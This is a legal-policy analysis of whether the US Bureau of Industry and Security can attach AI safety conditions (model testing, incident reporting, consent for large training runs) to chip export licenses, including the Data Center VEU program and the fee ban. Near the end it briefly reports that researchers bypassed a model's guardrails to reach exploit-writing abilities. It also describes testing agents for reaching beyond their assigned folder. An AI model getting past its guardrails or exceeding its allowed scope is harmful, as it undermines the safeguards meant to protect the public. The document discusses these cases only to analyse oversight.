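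A challenger would reply that controlling a use is different from controlling how carefully someone carries it out, since training a model is the same end use with or without safety tests. The challenger could add that Congress gave BIS direct power only over the activities of United States persons in six fields, and that BIS should not use license conditions to regulate a foreign company's activities.

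Those objections have some force, but they are too broad. If BIS could never regulate how chips are used, it could hardly require a recipient to guard its chips or screen its customers, since both concern how a company runs its data center. Congress also gave BIS express power to impose conditions on foreign persons. A condition tied to controlled chips is narrower than a general power over activities, because the recipient can still do what it likes on hardware that BIS doesn't control.

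On a **broad reading**, the power to refuse a license includes the power to approve it on any terms. No company has a right to an export license, and BIS can revoke one without notice. In paragraph (5)(A), Congress did not list any subjects that license conditions may not cover. The argument is that if BIS could lawfully deny the data center a license, the data center has no reason to complain when BIS offers it 50,000 chips with three clauses attached.

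BIS's power to refuse a license is itself limited, which weakens this argument. A refusal must serve the Act's purposes, so a condition should have to serve them too. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). The commission had told a couple that they could build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk along their part of the beach. The Court assumed that the commission could have refused the permit to protect the public's view of the ocean, but it struck down the condition because letting people walk along the beach would not protect the view from the road. *Nollan* concerned the constitutional protection of private property, so it would not govern a chip license for a foreign company, but it shows why the power to refuse a license doesn't automatically include the power to impose any lesser condition.

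Attaching a condition may not be a lesser power than refusing a license. If BIS refuses the license, the data center doesn't get the chips, but BIS gains no control over its research. Under clause C, the data center gets the chips but must ask for consent before its most ambitious training runs, possibly for years. The broad reading would also allow conditions unrelated to the purposes in § 4811, such as requiring the data center to buy its office furniture in North Carolina. It is hard to believe that Congress meant to allow this when it tied licensing to those purposes.

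The choice of reading decides most of the invented license:

| Clause | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: test large models before deployment | Not allowed | Allowed for weapons and cyberattack abilities, if the model is trained or run on the licensed chips | Allowed |
| B: report serious incidents within 72 hours | Allowed only for incidents such as diversion or access by a barred user | Allowed for incidents connected to the licensed chips and a purpose of the Act; accidents depend on foreign policy | Allowed |
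| C: no training run above 10^26 operations without consent | Not allowed, though BIS could ask for a log of large runs to look for barred customers | Possible, because training is a use of the chips, but BIS must connect the size of the run to a purpose | Allowed |

The middle reading fits the statute best, because the narrow reading adds a limit that Congress did not enact and the broad reading ignores the limit in the text. Under the middle reading, BIS should restrict clauses A and B to models trained or run on the licensed chips. As written, they apply to any of the recipient's models, including one trained and run entirely on chips from a Chinese supplier. Clause C needs the same restriction, but otherwise has the closest connection to the hardware, since training is what the chips are for. It is difficult, though, to show why a training run of that size threatens anything listed in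 § 4811.

Policy writers have so far made claims that fit easily within the middle reading. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a rebuilding.tech proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, asserts that ECRA authorizes BIS to set conditions but does not discuss how far that authority extends. Most of its examples are chip features, such as location verification, but one would slow the chips down to make them less useful for training dual-use models, which goes beyond preventing smuggling.

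The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* is more cautious. It counts export controls among the more promising existing powers but concludes that comprehensive federal oversight of AI would almost certainly need new legislation. That conclusion is about a national system for tracking and licensing both hardware and models. Adding a few terms to a license for one foreign data center requires much less authority. The case for such terms weakens, however, if BIS puts them in every license and so gradually builds a general system.

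### How a condition binds a company abroad

The Gulf data center has no contract with the US government. BIS would first reach it through the American exporter, which holds the license. Under BIS's licensing rules, the exporter is responsible for all the conditions except those directed at another party. The exporter must tell the data center in writing which conditions apply to it, and BIS can require the exporter to get the data center's written acknowledgment.

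If BIS directs clause A at the data center, the exporter is probably not liable just because the data center skips a test. But once the exporter knows about the skipped test, General Prohibition Ten would require it to stop repairing the chips. A careful exporter would therefore copy the clauses into its sales contract and reserve the right to suspend deliveries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also obtain promises from the data center itself. For some applications, the foreign recipient and purchaser must sign a statement on company letterhead or Form BIS-711. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, BIS may demand this statement case by case even when the rules would not otherwise require it. Under BIS's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, these statements become part of the Export Administration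 Regulations (EAR). BIS can also pause its deadline for deciding an application while it negotiates changes and gets the foreign parties to agree to them.

Breaking such a promise can have worse consequences than failing a test. If the data center promised to test its models while intending not to, the license would be void from the day BIS issued it, and every shipment would have been unlicensed. If the data center made the promise honestly but later decided not to test them, it would have to notify BIS in writing immediately, because BIS treats the statements people make to it as continuing in effect.

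Finally, the chips stay under American jurisdiction after they arrive. The Commerce, Treasury and Justice Departments explained this to foreign companies in a joint compliance note (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Morrison Foerster's *Tri-Seal Compliance Note Stresses Importance of Non-U.S. Persons Complying with U.S. Sanctions* quotes the note's summary of the rule, "the law follows the good". The U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2023) bans any "person" from violating a license, and the Act defines "person" to include foreign companies and foreign governments.

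An AI safety condition in a license lasts only as long as the export control that supports it, even if the chips remain under US jurisdiction. BIS normally issues a license for four years. Conditions on chips already delivered seem to continue after that, since the rule on ending conditions does not mention the license's expiry. But they generally end if the same chips could go to the recipient without a license. If BIS exempted the Gulf state from the license requirement as a diplomatic favor, the data center would be free of clauses A, B and C the same day, with all 50,000 chips still running.

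BIS also needs the host government's cooperation, because American officials cannot simply enter a data center in another country to check whether it has tested its models. Before issuing a license, BIS can ask the host government for assurances about the end use. If the host government or the recipient prevents a pre-license check, BIS can count that against the application. BIS therefore has considerable influence before the data center receives its chips, but less afterward.

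### What the Siberian pipeline dispute showed

The 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline shows what can happen when the host government refuses to cooperate. In June, President Reagan extended American controls to European companies, even for contracts they had already signed.

Dresser France, the French subsidiary of a Texas company, had agreed to supply compressors. The US government forbade the delivery, and the French government ordered the company to go ahead. When Dresser France shipped the first compressors, the Commerce Department cut it off from American exports. Dresser asked a federal judge in Washington for emergency relief and lost. Britain used a law protecting its trading interests to forbid several companies to comply with the American order. A Dutch court ordered an American-owned company to deliver equipment for the project, after finding that the United States had no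 jurisdiction under international law to prevent the delivery. Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

American law had worked much as Washington intended, but European governments made it not worth enforcing. A Gulf government could likewise order its own data center to ignore a safety condition, forcing the data center to choose between local penalties and losing future American chips.

The European Community also objected to the US government's use of private contracts. Some of the European manufacturers had promised in technology contracts to obey American export rules. The Community argued that a government that systematically encouraged such clauses was misusing freedom of contract to get around the limits on its jurisdiction. BIS would rely on similar promises to bind the Gulf data center.

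The hypothetical license is easier to defend than the 1982 controls because the data center would know the terms before it accepted the chips. BIS would lose this advantage if it added a condition after delivery. It could claim the power to add one because its regulations allow it to revise a license without notice. But a new limit on training, imposed after investors had paid for 50,000 chips, would resemble the retroactive controls that Europe resisted in 1982. BIS would do better to state all its safety terms at the start and get the host government to agree to them.

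### The ban on fees and the 25 percent charge

The clearest written limit on what BIS can ask for is a ban on fees. In § 4815(c), Congress barred any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for a license or other authorization. The 1979 Act's shorter version mentioned only the submission and processing of a license application. A deal over chips for China has now raised the question of how far the ban extends.

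In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25 percent, but he did not say what the percentage would apply to. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes how the government put the deal into effect in January.

The President imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, instead of BIS charging for the license. The next day, BIS published its January rule on H200-class chips for China, which requires a US laboratory to test the chips before they go to China. A chip made in Taiwan, which could otherwise have gone straight to China, must therefore enter the United States first, where the importer pays the tariff. On chips worth $1 billion, the tariff would be $250 million.

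The tariff has broad exemptions for chips that stay in the country, including chips for American data centers, startups, research and the public sector, so it is unclear whether anyone importing chips for domestic use will ever pay it.

Opponents can argue that the tariff is in effect a fee for an export license. Congress used the broad phrase "in connection with", which arguably covers a charge under a different statute if the charge is part of the licensing deal. The tariff and the BIS rule came out a day apart and implemented the same announcement. The government can reply that the importer owes the tariff because the chips have entered the country, and that it might apply to some chips for domestic use. Chips made in the United States and sold to China would not be subject to the tariff, which would be odd if it were a license fee.

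The government's reply is stronger in form than in substance. If BIS had allowed the laboratory tests in Taiwan, chips made there could have gone to China without anyone paying the tariff. The testing requirement exposes them to the tariff, so the charge depends heavily on the license. Still, Congress barred fees connected with an application and did not expressly bar every payment connected with an export, so a court that read the words strictly could uphold the tariff. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no judicial decision interpreting the ban. Two Nvidia shareholders had relied on the ban in a Delaware lawsuit, but they sought access to company records and did not ask the court to cancel the deal.

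The tariff also needs its own legal basis. The President relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power includes charging fees on imports. In February 2026, it ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a different statute, for economic emergencies, does not authorize tariffs, but noted that Section 232 does authorize duties.

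The chip tariff may not be meant to adjust imports. The Commerce Secretary had found that the United States depended too much on foreign chips, but taxing chips that enter the country only to be tested does little to reduce that dependence. Supporters could answer that the tariff gives companies a reason to make their export chips in America.

### The constitutional ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause also forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any state, and Congress cannot waive this limit. The Supreme Court has applied the clause to taxes that directly burden exporting as well as to taxes on the goods themselves. It struck down taxes on marine insurance for export shipments and a tax on bills of lading, the shipping documents for exported goods. But it allows general taxes that also fall on exporters, such as an income tax on a company that does most of its business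 abroad.

The government's best defense is again that it collects the chip tariff on import. But the Court has said that a general tax must not fall on goods because they are intended for export. The chip tariff looks much like such a tax, because it exempts most domestic uses and falls on chips that enter the United States only to be re-exported.

The Court also allows a "user fee" on exports, which is a payment for a government service. A user fee should match the exporter's use of the service. The 25 percent charge depends on the value of the chips, so it would rise with Nvidia's prices even if the government's work stayed the same. The government does not appear to have defended the charge as a user fee.

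ECRA and the Constitution together leave BIS very little room to charge for an export license. A fee that covered no more than the cost of reviewing an application might satisfy the Constitution, but § 4815(c) forbids it. The government might argue that a much larger payment is not a "fee", but that argument would make the payment look more like an export tax. If the invented license required the Gulf data center's supplier to pay the Treasury a share of the sale before the chips left the United States, the requirement would probably be unlawful under either ECRA or the Constitution.

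### What the ban on fees implies for other conditions

BIS could argue that Congress knew how to rule out a condition and ruled out only this one, so BIS may require safety tests. The argument has some force under paragraph (16), which lets BIS take necessary actions unless the law otherwise prohibits them.

But the ban on fees is weak evidence of how wide the power to impose conditions is, because Congress had a separate reason to include it. The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 lets federal agencies charge for many of their services. Without § 4815(c), BIS might have used that law to charge applicants for processing their licenses. Congress would have needed the ban even if it thought BIS could impose conditions only to prevent diversion.

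The ban on fees weakens the broad reading more. BIS can refuse a license outright when refusal serves the Act, but it can't charge even one dollar to approve the same license. At least where money is concerned, the power to refuse a license does not include the power to approve it on any terms. Supporters of the broad reading can treat fees as a special exception, but they can no longer rely on logic alone to show that the power to refuse includes the power to set conditions.

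The ban on fees would also affect how BIS designs a safety condition. Under clause A, the data center could hire a private laboratory to test its models. The laboratory would charge for this, but the government would not, and BIS's January rule already requires outside testing of the chips themselves. If a government institute did the tests and billed the data center before BIS decided on the license, the charge would probably be unlawful. Clause C raises the same issue each time the data center asks for consent to a large training run. Congress extended the ban to any "other request made in connection with any regulation" under the Act, so BIS would probably have to review those requests at its own expense.

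## The Validated End User program for data centers

BIS can approve a customer as well as a shipment. From October 2024 to November 2026, its regulations included an authorization called Data Center Validated End User (Data Center VEU). A data center that passed a security review and accepted continuing duties could receive AI chips without a separate license for each order. None of the duties BIS published required a company to make its models safer. BIS could probably bring the program back and add safety duties without a new law, but each duty would have to serve one of ECRA's purposes.

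### How a data center could qualify

BIS took the idea from an older program for companies in China and India, which Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) dates to 2007. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended that program to data centers in any country where AI chips needed a license, except countries in group D:5. The Gulf data center in the invented license could therefore have applied.

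The data center could apply in its own name, whereas the seller usually applies for an ordinary license. It had to disclose:

- its current and potential customers, unless a law or some other exceptional obstacle prevented this
- its dealings with companies on US sanctions and export control lists
- its physical security, computer security and rules for staff access
- its network design, its service providers and its plan for keeping prohibited technology out
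- how much computing power each intended use required
- how it would identify, investigate and report incidents, as part of its information security plan

Under BIS's *Information Required in Requests for VEU Authorization*, someone with authority to bind the company also had to sign a statement promising that the company would obey the program's limits on use and let American officials carry out on-site reviews.

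A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments then reviewed the request. They considered the company's compliance record, its technology plans, its foreign business ties, and its ability to guard against "misuse and diversion of computing resources". They also looked at how well the host country controlled its own exports.

BIS was less clear about whether the host government also had to give assurances. Its explanation of the rule told interested companies that their government would need to give assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. But the binding text did not mention them, and BIS's announcement, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), said only that the program "may include" them. BIS seems to have left itself free to approve a data center without them.

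If the committee approved the request, BIS sent the company a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions. BIS's examples of conditions included securing the site, keeping out people who worked for companies on its Entity List, and limiting the computing power that the data center could provide to companies or countries of concern. Twice a year, the data center also had to report its stock of chips, when they had arrived, and how it and its customers were using its computing power.

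BIS could revise, suspend or revoke all or part of the authorization. It used the same power under the older program when its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed a former Intel subsidiary in Dalian and the Chinese chip operations of Samsung and SK hynix from the approved list. The companies had about four months before the change took effect.

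### Universal and national authorizations

BIS rebuilt the program in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The rule extended licensing worldwide, which made VEU status much more valuable because it had previously been useful only in certain regions.

The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* counts 18 favored countries, which faced few limits. Embargoed countries such as China could expect refusals. For all other countries, BIS would approve chips up to a certain quantity, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*.

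The two new forms of VEU status followed this division. A universal VEU was a company headquartered in the United States or a favored country, and it could use its status to build data centers in many countries. A national VEU had approval for one country. If that country was in the middle group, its government also needed an arrangement with the United States.

BIS limited how many chips each kind of VEU could place abroad. National VEUs had a quantity limit for each country. A universal VEU could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the favored countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country in the middle group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of one million H200 chips could have placed at most 70,000 of them in Saudi Arabia.

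BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set out new security rules that were much more detailed than those of the October program. Data centers had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an independent assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

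BIS also required companies to protect the weights of the most advanced models against theft. For example, if an interface could output data fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the company had to restrict the interface to a narrow set of functions. For a model with one terabyte of weights, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. Companies would have had until January 15, 2026 to comply with these and the other baseline security rules.

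Some of the duties went well beyond physical security. A VEU had to follow US restrictions on investing in certain foreign technology companies, even if it was not American and they would not otherwise apply. It had to stop depending on advanced chips made by companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. It also had to ensure that no one used controlled items for human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance.

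The guidelines even restricted training. Without BIS's consent, a VEU and its parent and subsidiary companies could not train a model outside the United States and the favored countries if the rule's control on weights covered that model. They could fine-tune such a model there, or train it further after its original training, if this used no more than 25 percent of the original training operations. Clause C of the invented license is similar, but it applies because of the size of a training run, while the VEU restriction also depended on the run's location and the customer.

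### How the program ended

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, the Commerce Department argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Chipmakers had opposed the rule, and Microsoft president Brad Smith had told senators that it made 120 countries doubt whether they could rely on American AI. The European Commission welcomed the decision.

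The rule stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and confirmed that it had never enforced the rule. Holland & Knight lists the Data Center VEU among the provisions BIS removed, so BIS did not simply restore the October 2024 version.

The older VEU program probably remains in 15 CFR § 748.15. It predates the AI Diffusion Rule by many years, and Holland & Knight mentions the removal of only the data center authorization. But the older program covers only China and India, so a data center in the Gulf cannot use it.

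No data center is publicly known to have received VEU status. Nixon Peabody found none on the public list when the program opened. BIS had to publish the name and location of every approved data center, so the lack of known approvals is stronger evidence of absence than the lack of known safety conditions in unpublished licenses. BIS expected only about ten applications under the October 2024 rule, and the program had little time to attract them. BIS replaced the rule in January 2025 and announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the replacement.

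BIS still approves some AI chip customers by name through its UAE list, and companies not on the list can apply to join. BIS reviews applications case by case, considering national security, foreign policy and the company's ability to comply, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined", so BIS may have room to ask applicants how they test their models.

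### Whether any duty concerned dangerous models

Most VEU duties were security conditions. A few governed how companies used their chips, but none required a company to find out whether its own models were dangerous or to make them safer.

| Duty | Version | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the site, the computer systems and the staff | 2024 and 2025 | Security |
| Admit American officials for on-site reviews | 2024 and 2025 | Security, though officials could also have checked safety duties |
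| Limit computing power for parties of concern | 2024 | Security |
| Report how customers use computing power | 2024 | Security, though the reports might also have revealed large training runs |
| Obtain host-government assurances of "safe and secure use" | 2024, in BIS's explanation only | Unclear, because BIS did not define "safe" |
| Keep to the caps on chips placed abroad | 2025 | Security |
| Get consent to train the most advanced models in certain places or for certain customers | 2025 | Security, though it restricted training itself |
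| Prevent use for human rights abuses | 2025 | Neither, because it concerned what people did with chips and not how safe a model was |

BIS knew that the models themselves could be dangerous. When it explained the October 2024 rule, it warned that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In January 2025 it also quoted a presidential memorandum warning that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. That includes accidents, but BIS did not require VEUs to do anything about them beyond securing their data centers.

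An exemption in the January guidelines shows that the program had little to do with making models safe. BIS stated that none of the duties prevented a company from intentionally publishing its model weights. A VEU that trained a model capable of helping terrorists build a biological weapon could therefore have posted the weights online without breaking the guidelines. If BIS had been trying to make companies' models safer, it would probably not have exempted publication, which is the hardest form of release to reverse.

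### What a company's choice changes

BIS presented the October 2024 program as an exchange in which data centers that met national security requirements would get easier access to chips. Companies were fairly free to decline. Under BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, a company whose request failed faced no new license requirement and could still receive chips under ordinary licenses.

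A company's consent can't give a federal agency a power that Congress withheld, so BIS couldn't justify attaching any duty it liked to an authorization by arguing that nobody had to accept it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court stated the general rule that an agency has no power to act until Congress confers it.

ECRA does not appear to make an exception for voluntary programs. The power it gives BIS to impose conditions and its ban on fees both apply to licenses and "other authorizations." If a company's consent were enough to make a condition lawful, BIS could sell VEU status despite that ban. BIS also did not claim a separate power to make bargains when it created the Data Center VEU. It relied on the same parts of ECRA that it uses for ordinary licensing.

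Letting companies choose whether to join does help BIS show that it is restricting exports only as far as necessary. If a data center can decline VEU status and still get an ordinary license without safety duties, BIS can argue that the program adds no restriction. That argument would fail if BIS refused ordinary licenses to companies that declined, because the duties would then be compulsory in practice. The January 2025 guidelines made the choice harder to reverse, since a company that accepted the duties and broke them could lose access to ordinary licenses as well.

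Consent from the host government would also reduce the risk of a conflict like the Siberian pipeline dispute. A government that had promised safe use and agreed to inspections would find it harder to object to a testing duty.

VEU status also gives BIS a better argument than an ordinary license does for requiring tests of models trained on unrelated hardware. A VEU can receive repeated shipments because BIS trusts the company, and the company's conduct elsewhere is relevant to that trust. The January 2025 limits on training took this approach, applying to the whole corporate group regardless of which chips it used. BIS could defend a duty to test all of a VEU's models in the same way, but it would have to explain why careless testing of models trained on other hardware makes it risky to send the company American chips.

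The limit on computing power for parties of concern is a useful precedent for safety conditions. WilmerHale notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not itself subject to the EAR, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. Yet BIS listed a cap on that service as an example of a VEU condition. These positions are consistent if BIS was controlling what the data center did with its chips, which is the middle reading of the power to impose conditions. Training a model is not an export either, so BIS could use the same reasoning to defend a safety duty. But this reasoning reflects only BIS's view of its own power, and no court has ruled on it.

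The program's voluntary nature reduces the likelihood of a lawsuit much more than it expands what BIS may lawfully demand. A company that has applied for Validated End User status and wants to keep it has little reason to challenge the terms. BIS could therefore enforce a legally doubtful condition for years, but a court could still strike it down if someone with the right to sue challenged it.

### What a new rule would have to say

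BIS could restore the program and add safety duties without going through Congress. It created the Data Center VEU by regulation, without first asking for public comment, because ECRA exempts such rules from the usual comment requirement, and it could use the same process again. BIS would have to address several matters in the new rule to give the safety duties a good chance of surviving in court.

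To justify these duties, BIS could reuse its earlier findings about weapons and cyberattacks. But it made those findings mainly to justify keeping chips and models away from hostile governments and other malicious users. It would now have to add that an untested model from a trustworthy company could also help a stranger with weapons or cyberattacks. For duties aimed only at accidents, BIS would have to rely on a declared foreign policy aim.

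BIS should put the testing duty in the binding text and define which models it covers, which dangers the company must test for, and who receives the results. An invented example is: "Before giving outside users access to a model trained or run on authorized chips, a validated end user must test whether the model can substantially help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and must send BIS the results." This is close to clause A of the invented license, but it names only dangers that ECRA covers and applies only to models that use the authorized chips. BIS would still have to set a minimum size so that the duty did not apply to every small program in the data center.

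BIS would have to drop or narrow the old exemption for published model weights. Otherwise, a company could skip the test by publishing the model's weights instead of offering the model to paying customers.

The rule should state that a company may decline VEU status and still apply for ordinary licenses on the usual terms. It should also warn companies, before they spend money on a data center, that BIS can change or revoke the status.

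Even a carefully written rule could not make the duties permanent. Like conditions in an ordinary license, they would lose their legal basis if the underlying export control ended.

The harder problem may be finding companies that want to join. A data center in the Gulf can already expect approval, and American companies in the five countries added in November usually don't need a license. Few companies would accept model testing and inspections to avoid applying for a license they expect to get anyway. BIS could make VEU status more attractive by granting ordinary licenses more slowly or less often, but the safety duties would then look less voluntary.

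## Requiring safety evaluations

A safety evaluation is a set of tests that shows whether an AI model could cause serious harm. Some evaluations measure what the model can do. Testers might ask it how to grow a dangerous pathogen and have specialists judge whether the answers would help an untrained person, or they might see whether it can break into a practice network. Others measure how the model behaves, for example whether an agent told to work in one folder opens others to finish sooner. Clause A of the invented license mentions only dangerous capabilities, so the Gulf data center could skip the tests of behavior.

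BIS could probably enforce a version of clause A that covers weapons and cyberattacks, applies to models that depend on the licensed chips, and specifies which test the data center must run.

### What clause A would require

The company operating the data center would have to test each large model after training it and before deploying it. The clause doesn't define deployment. If it means offering the model to customers, the company could skip the test for an agent that only its own staff use, even if that agent maintains the company's servers and has every password. The clause also doesn't cover updates, so a model that passes in March could train on 40,000 chemistry papers in June without being tested again, even though the new training might change what it can do.

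A bigger gap is that clause A requires a test but not a good result. The company running the data center could learn that its model gives very good advice on making nerve agents, file the report, and release the model immediately without violating the license. BIS could close this gap by forbidding release until the company has fixed the problem. That would prevent more harm, but BIS would be deciding whether a foreign company may release its own product, which is harder to defend as a restriction that goes no further than necessary. A milder option is to require the company to send BIS the results. BIS could then respond to a bad result by withholding approval for any chips it had not yet cleared for shipment.

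The data center would pay for the tests, whether it used its own staff or hired a laboratory. BIS could not bill the data center for the tests without conflicting with ECRA's ban on fees.

### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

The nearest precedent is a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on sales to China and Macau, issued on January 13, 2026 and effective two days later. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X both qualify. If an applicant makes a series of certifications, BIS now reviews its application for these chips case by case instead of presuming denial, though BIS can still refuse the license. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the change applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes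 denial for chips that would reach China from another country.

The applicant must certify or show that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers
- the total computing power of the product shipped to China and Macau will be at most 50 percent of what the seller has shipped to American customers since the product's launch, so a seller that had shipped 400,000 chips at home could send 200,000
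- the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons uses
- the recipient screens its customers to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely, and has disclosed any remote customers from China, Russia and six other places
- the site is physically secure
- an independent laboratory will check every shipment before it leaves the United States

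The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and may gain nothing from the export except its fee. It can test a sample of the chips, but it must choose the sample itself. It then confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds do not exceed the figures in the application, and the exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. BIS described the testing as a check of "performance and security" when it announced the rule, but the rule requires the laboratory to check only the chips' technical capabilities and functions.

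This supports clause A because BIS required an outside test in exchange for better treatment. It relied on its general licensing powers under ECRA and cited no special authority to order tests. No court has reviewed the rule, but a challenger would have trouble arguing that independent testing does not belong in export licensing.

The chip test, though, checks whether the applicant described its goods accurately, which BIS must know to license them. Clause A would test a model that the buyer may not have built when BIS issues the license. A bad result on the chip test stops the shipment, but a model might fail its evaluation a year after the chips arrived. The laboratory also checks the chips against a fixed number, and nobody has agreed on a comparable number for how much a model helps with biological weapons.

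Another term in the January rule is a closer precedent than the chip test. If the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. The recipient and its customers also may not give barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. BIS is therefore already using chip licensing to restrict what happens to the resulting models. But the term restricts who receives a model, not what the model can do, so a company could give a model with alarming virology capabilities to every user it had disclosed.

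### BIS's argument for the test

To defend clause A, BIS would have to establish that:

1. The licensed chips enable the data center to train or run the model.
2. The model could help someone carry out a threat listed in ECRA.
3. A test is necessary to find out whether it would.
4. The test therefore controls a use of the chips for a purpose that Congress approved.

The claim about the chips is strongest when the data center's operator trains a very large model from scratch. In January 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS treated large clusters of advanced chips as necessary for training the most advanced models. The claim is much weaker if the operator downloads a published model and adapts it over a weekend on 300 chips. Nearly all of that model's information about pathogens came from training done by someone else. The licensed chips would still run the model, but many other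 chips could too. BIS could address this by exempting published models that the operator has barely changed.

BIS gained new evidence about the threat in June 2026, when the government became alarmed about two models from the American company Anthropic. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Fable 5 is a version of it with extra guardrails for public use. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the guardrails and gain access to the unrestricted abilities, including writing working code to exploit previously unknown flaws. A model with those abilities could help someone attack a power grid.

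Anthropic's response points to a weakness in the argument. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports the company's claim that the methods were "simple" and that other public models had similar workarounds. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, restricting one more model achieves little. Since Congress allowed controls "only to the extent necessary", a good test would measure what the model adds to the help already available. Size is also a crude guide to danger. If the data center trained a very large model to forecast the weather, clause A would require it to test that model for knowledge of anthrax.

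A challenger could also argue that the test isn't necessary because it doesn't work well enough. Anthropic released Fable with guardrails meant to make it safe for the public, and an outside company still got past them. Testers can miss an ability because they ask the wrong questions, and a model that fails an exercise may later succeed with better software around it. These limits are real, but a control can be necessary without being perfect. The January rule accepts a sample of chips, which could also miss a bad one. BIS would have a harder case if the data center already ran good tests of its own, because repeating them would add cost but little information.

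### From the chip to the model

The argument is most vulnerable where it moves from the exported item to the resulting model. Suppose BIS licenses a machine tool for a foreign car factory. BIS can forbid the factory to make missile parts with the tool, but it would be surprising if BIS could also require the factory to crash-test every car, even though cars kill people and the tool helped build them. A challenger would argue that a model, like the car, is a separate product that a foreign company made and the United States never exported.

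BIS could answer that ECRA's purposes include keeping items out of weapons programs but not crash safety. A fairer comparison would be a factory that uses the tool to make dairy valves, some of which could also handle the chemicals in nerve agents. A condition requiring the factory to identify those valves before selling any seems much closer to ordinary export control. Clause A resembles this condition as long as the tests look for a listed threat.

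Several BIS policies already connect chips to models. In May 2025, BIS warned that it could add a foreign company to the Entity List for training a model for a Chinese company if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as focusing on both where the hardware goes and how companies make computing power available after shipment. Katten adds that the rule also covers a data center's customers if they train models for companies in restricted countries. However, these policies all concern parties that BIS distrusts, and none requires a trusted company to find out what its own model can do.

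BIS gave up its clearest way to control the model directly when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. That removed the control on model weights and, according to Holland & Knight, the accompanying foreign direct product rule, which extended the control to weights produced abroad. The Gulf company's model therefore probably falls outside the EAR, and BIS would have to base clause A on the chips. A challenger could cite the removal as a sign that BIS no longer wants to regulate models, but removing a licensing requirement for weights did not change BIS's statutory power to set conditions on chips.

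In June 2026, the Commerce Department tried to control models without a published rule. It sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter cited ECRA's provision for interim controls on emerging technologies, § 4817(b)(1), and a regulation on military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave Commerce factual grounds for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on that basis unprecedented. The firm also notes that BIS had not treated remote use of software as an export in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

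Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a related objection. A user who sends a question to Fable receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the technology to that user. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because BIS does not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can work backward from the program to its source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued in June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

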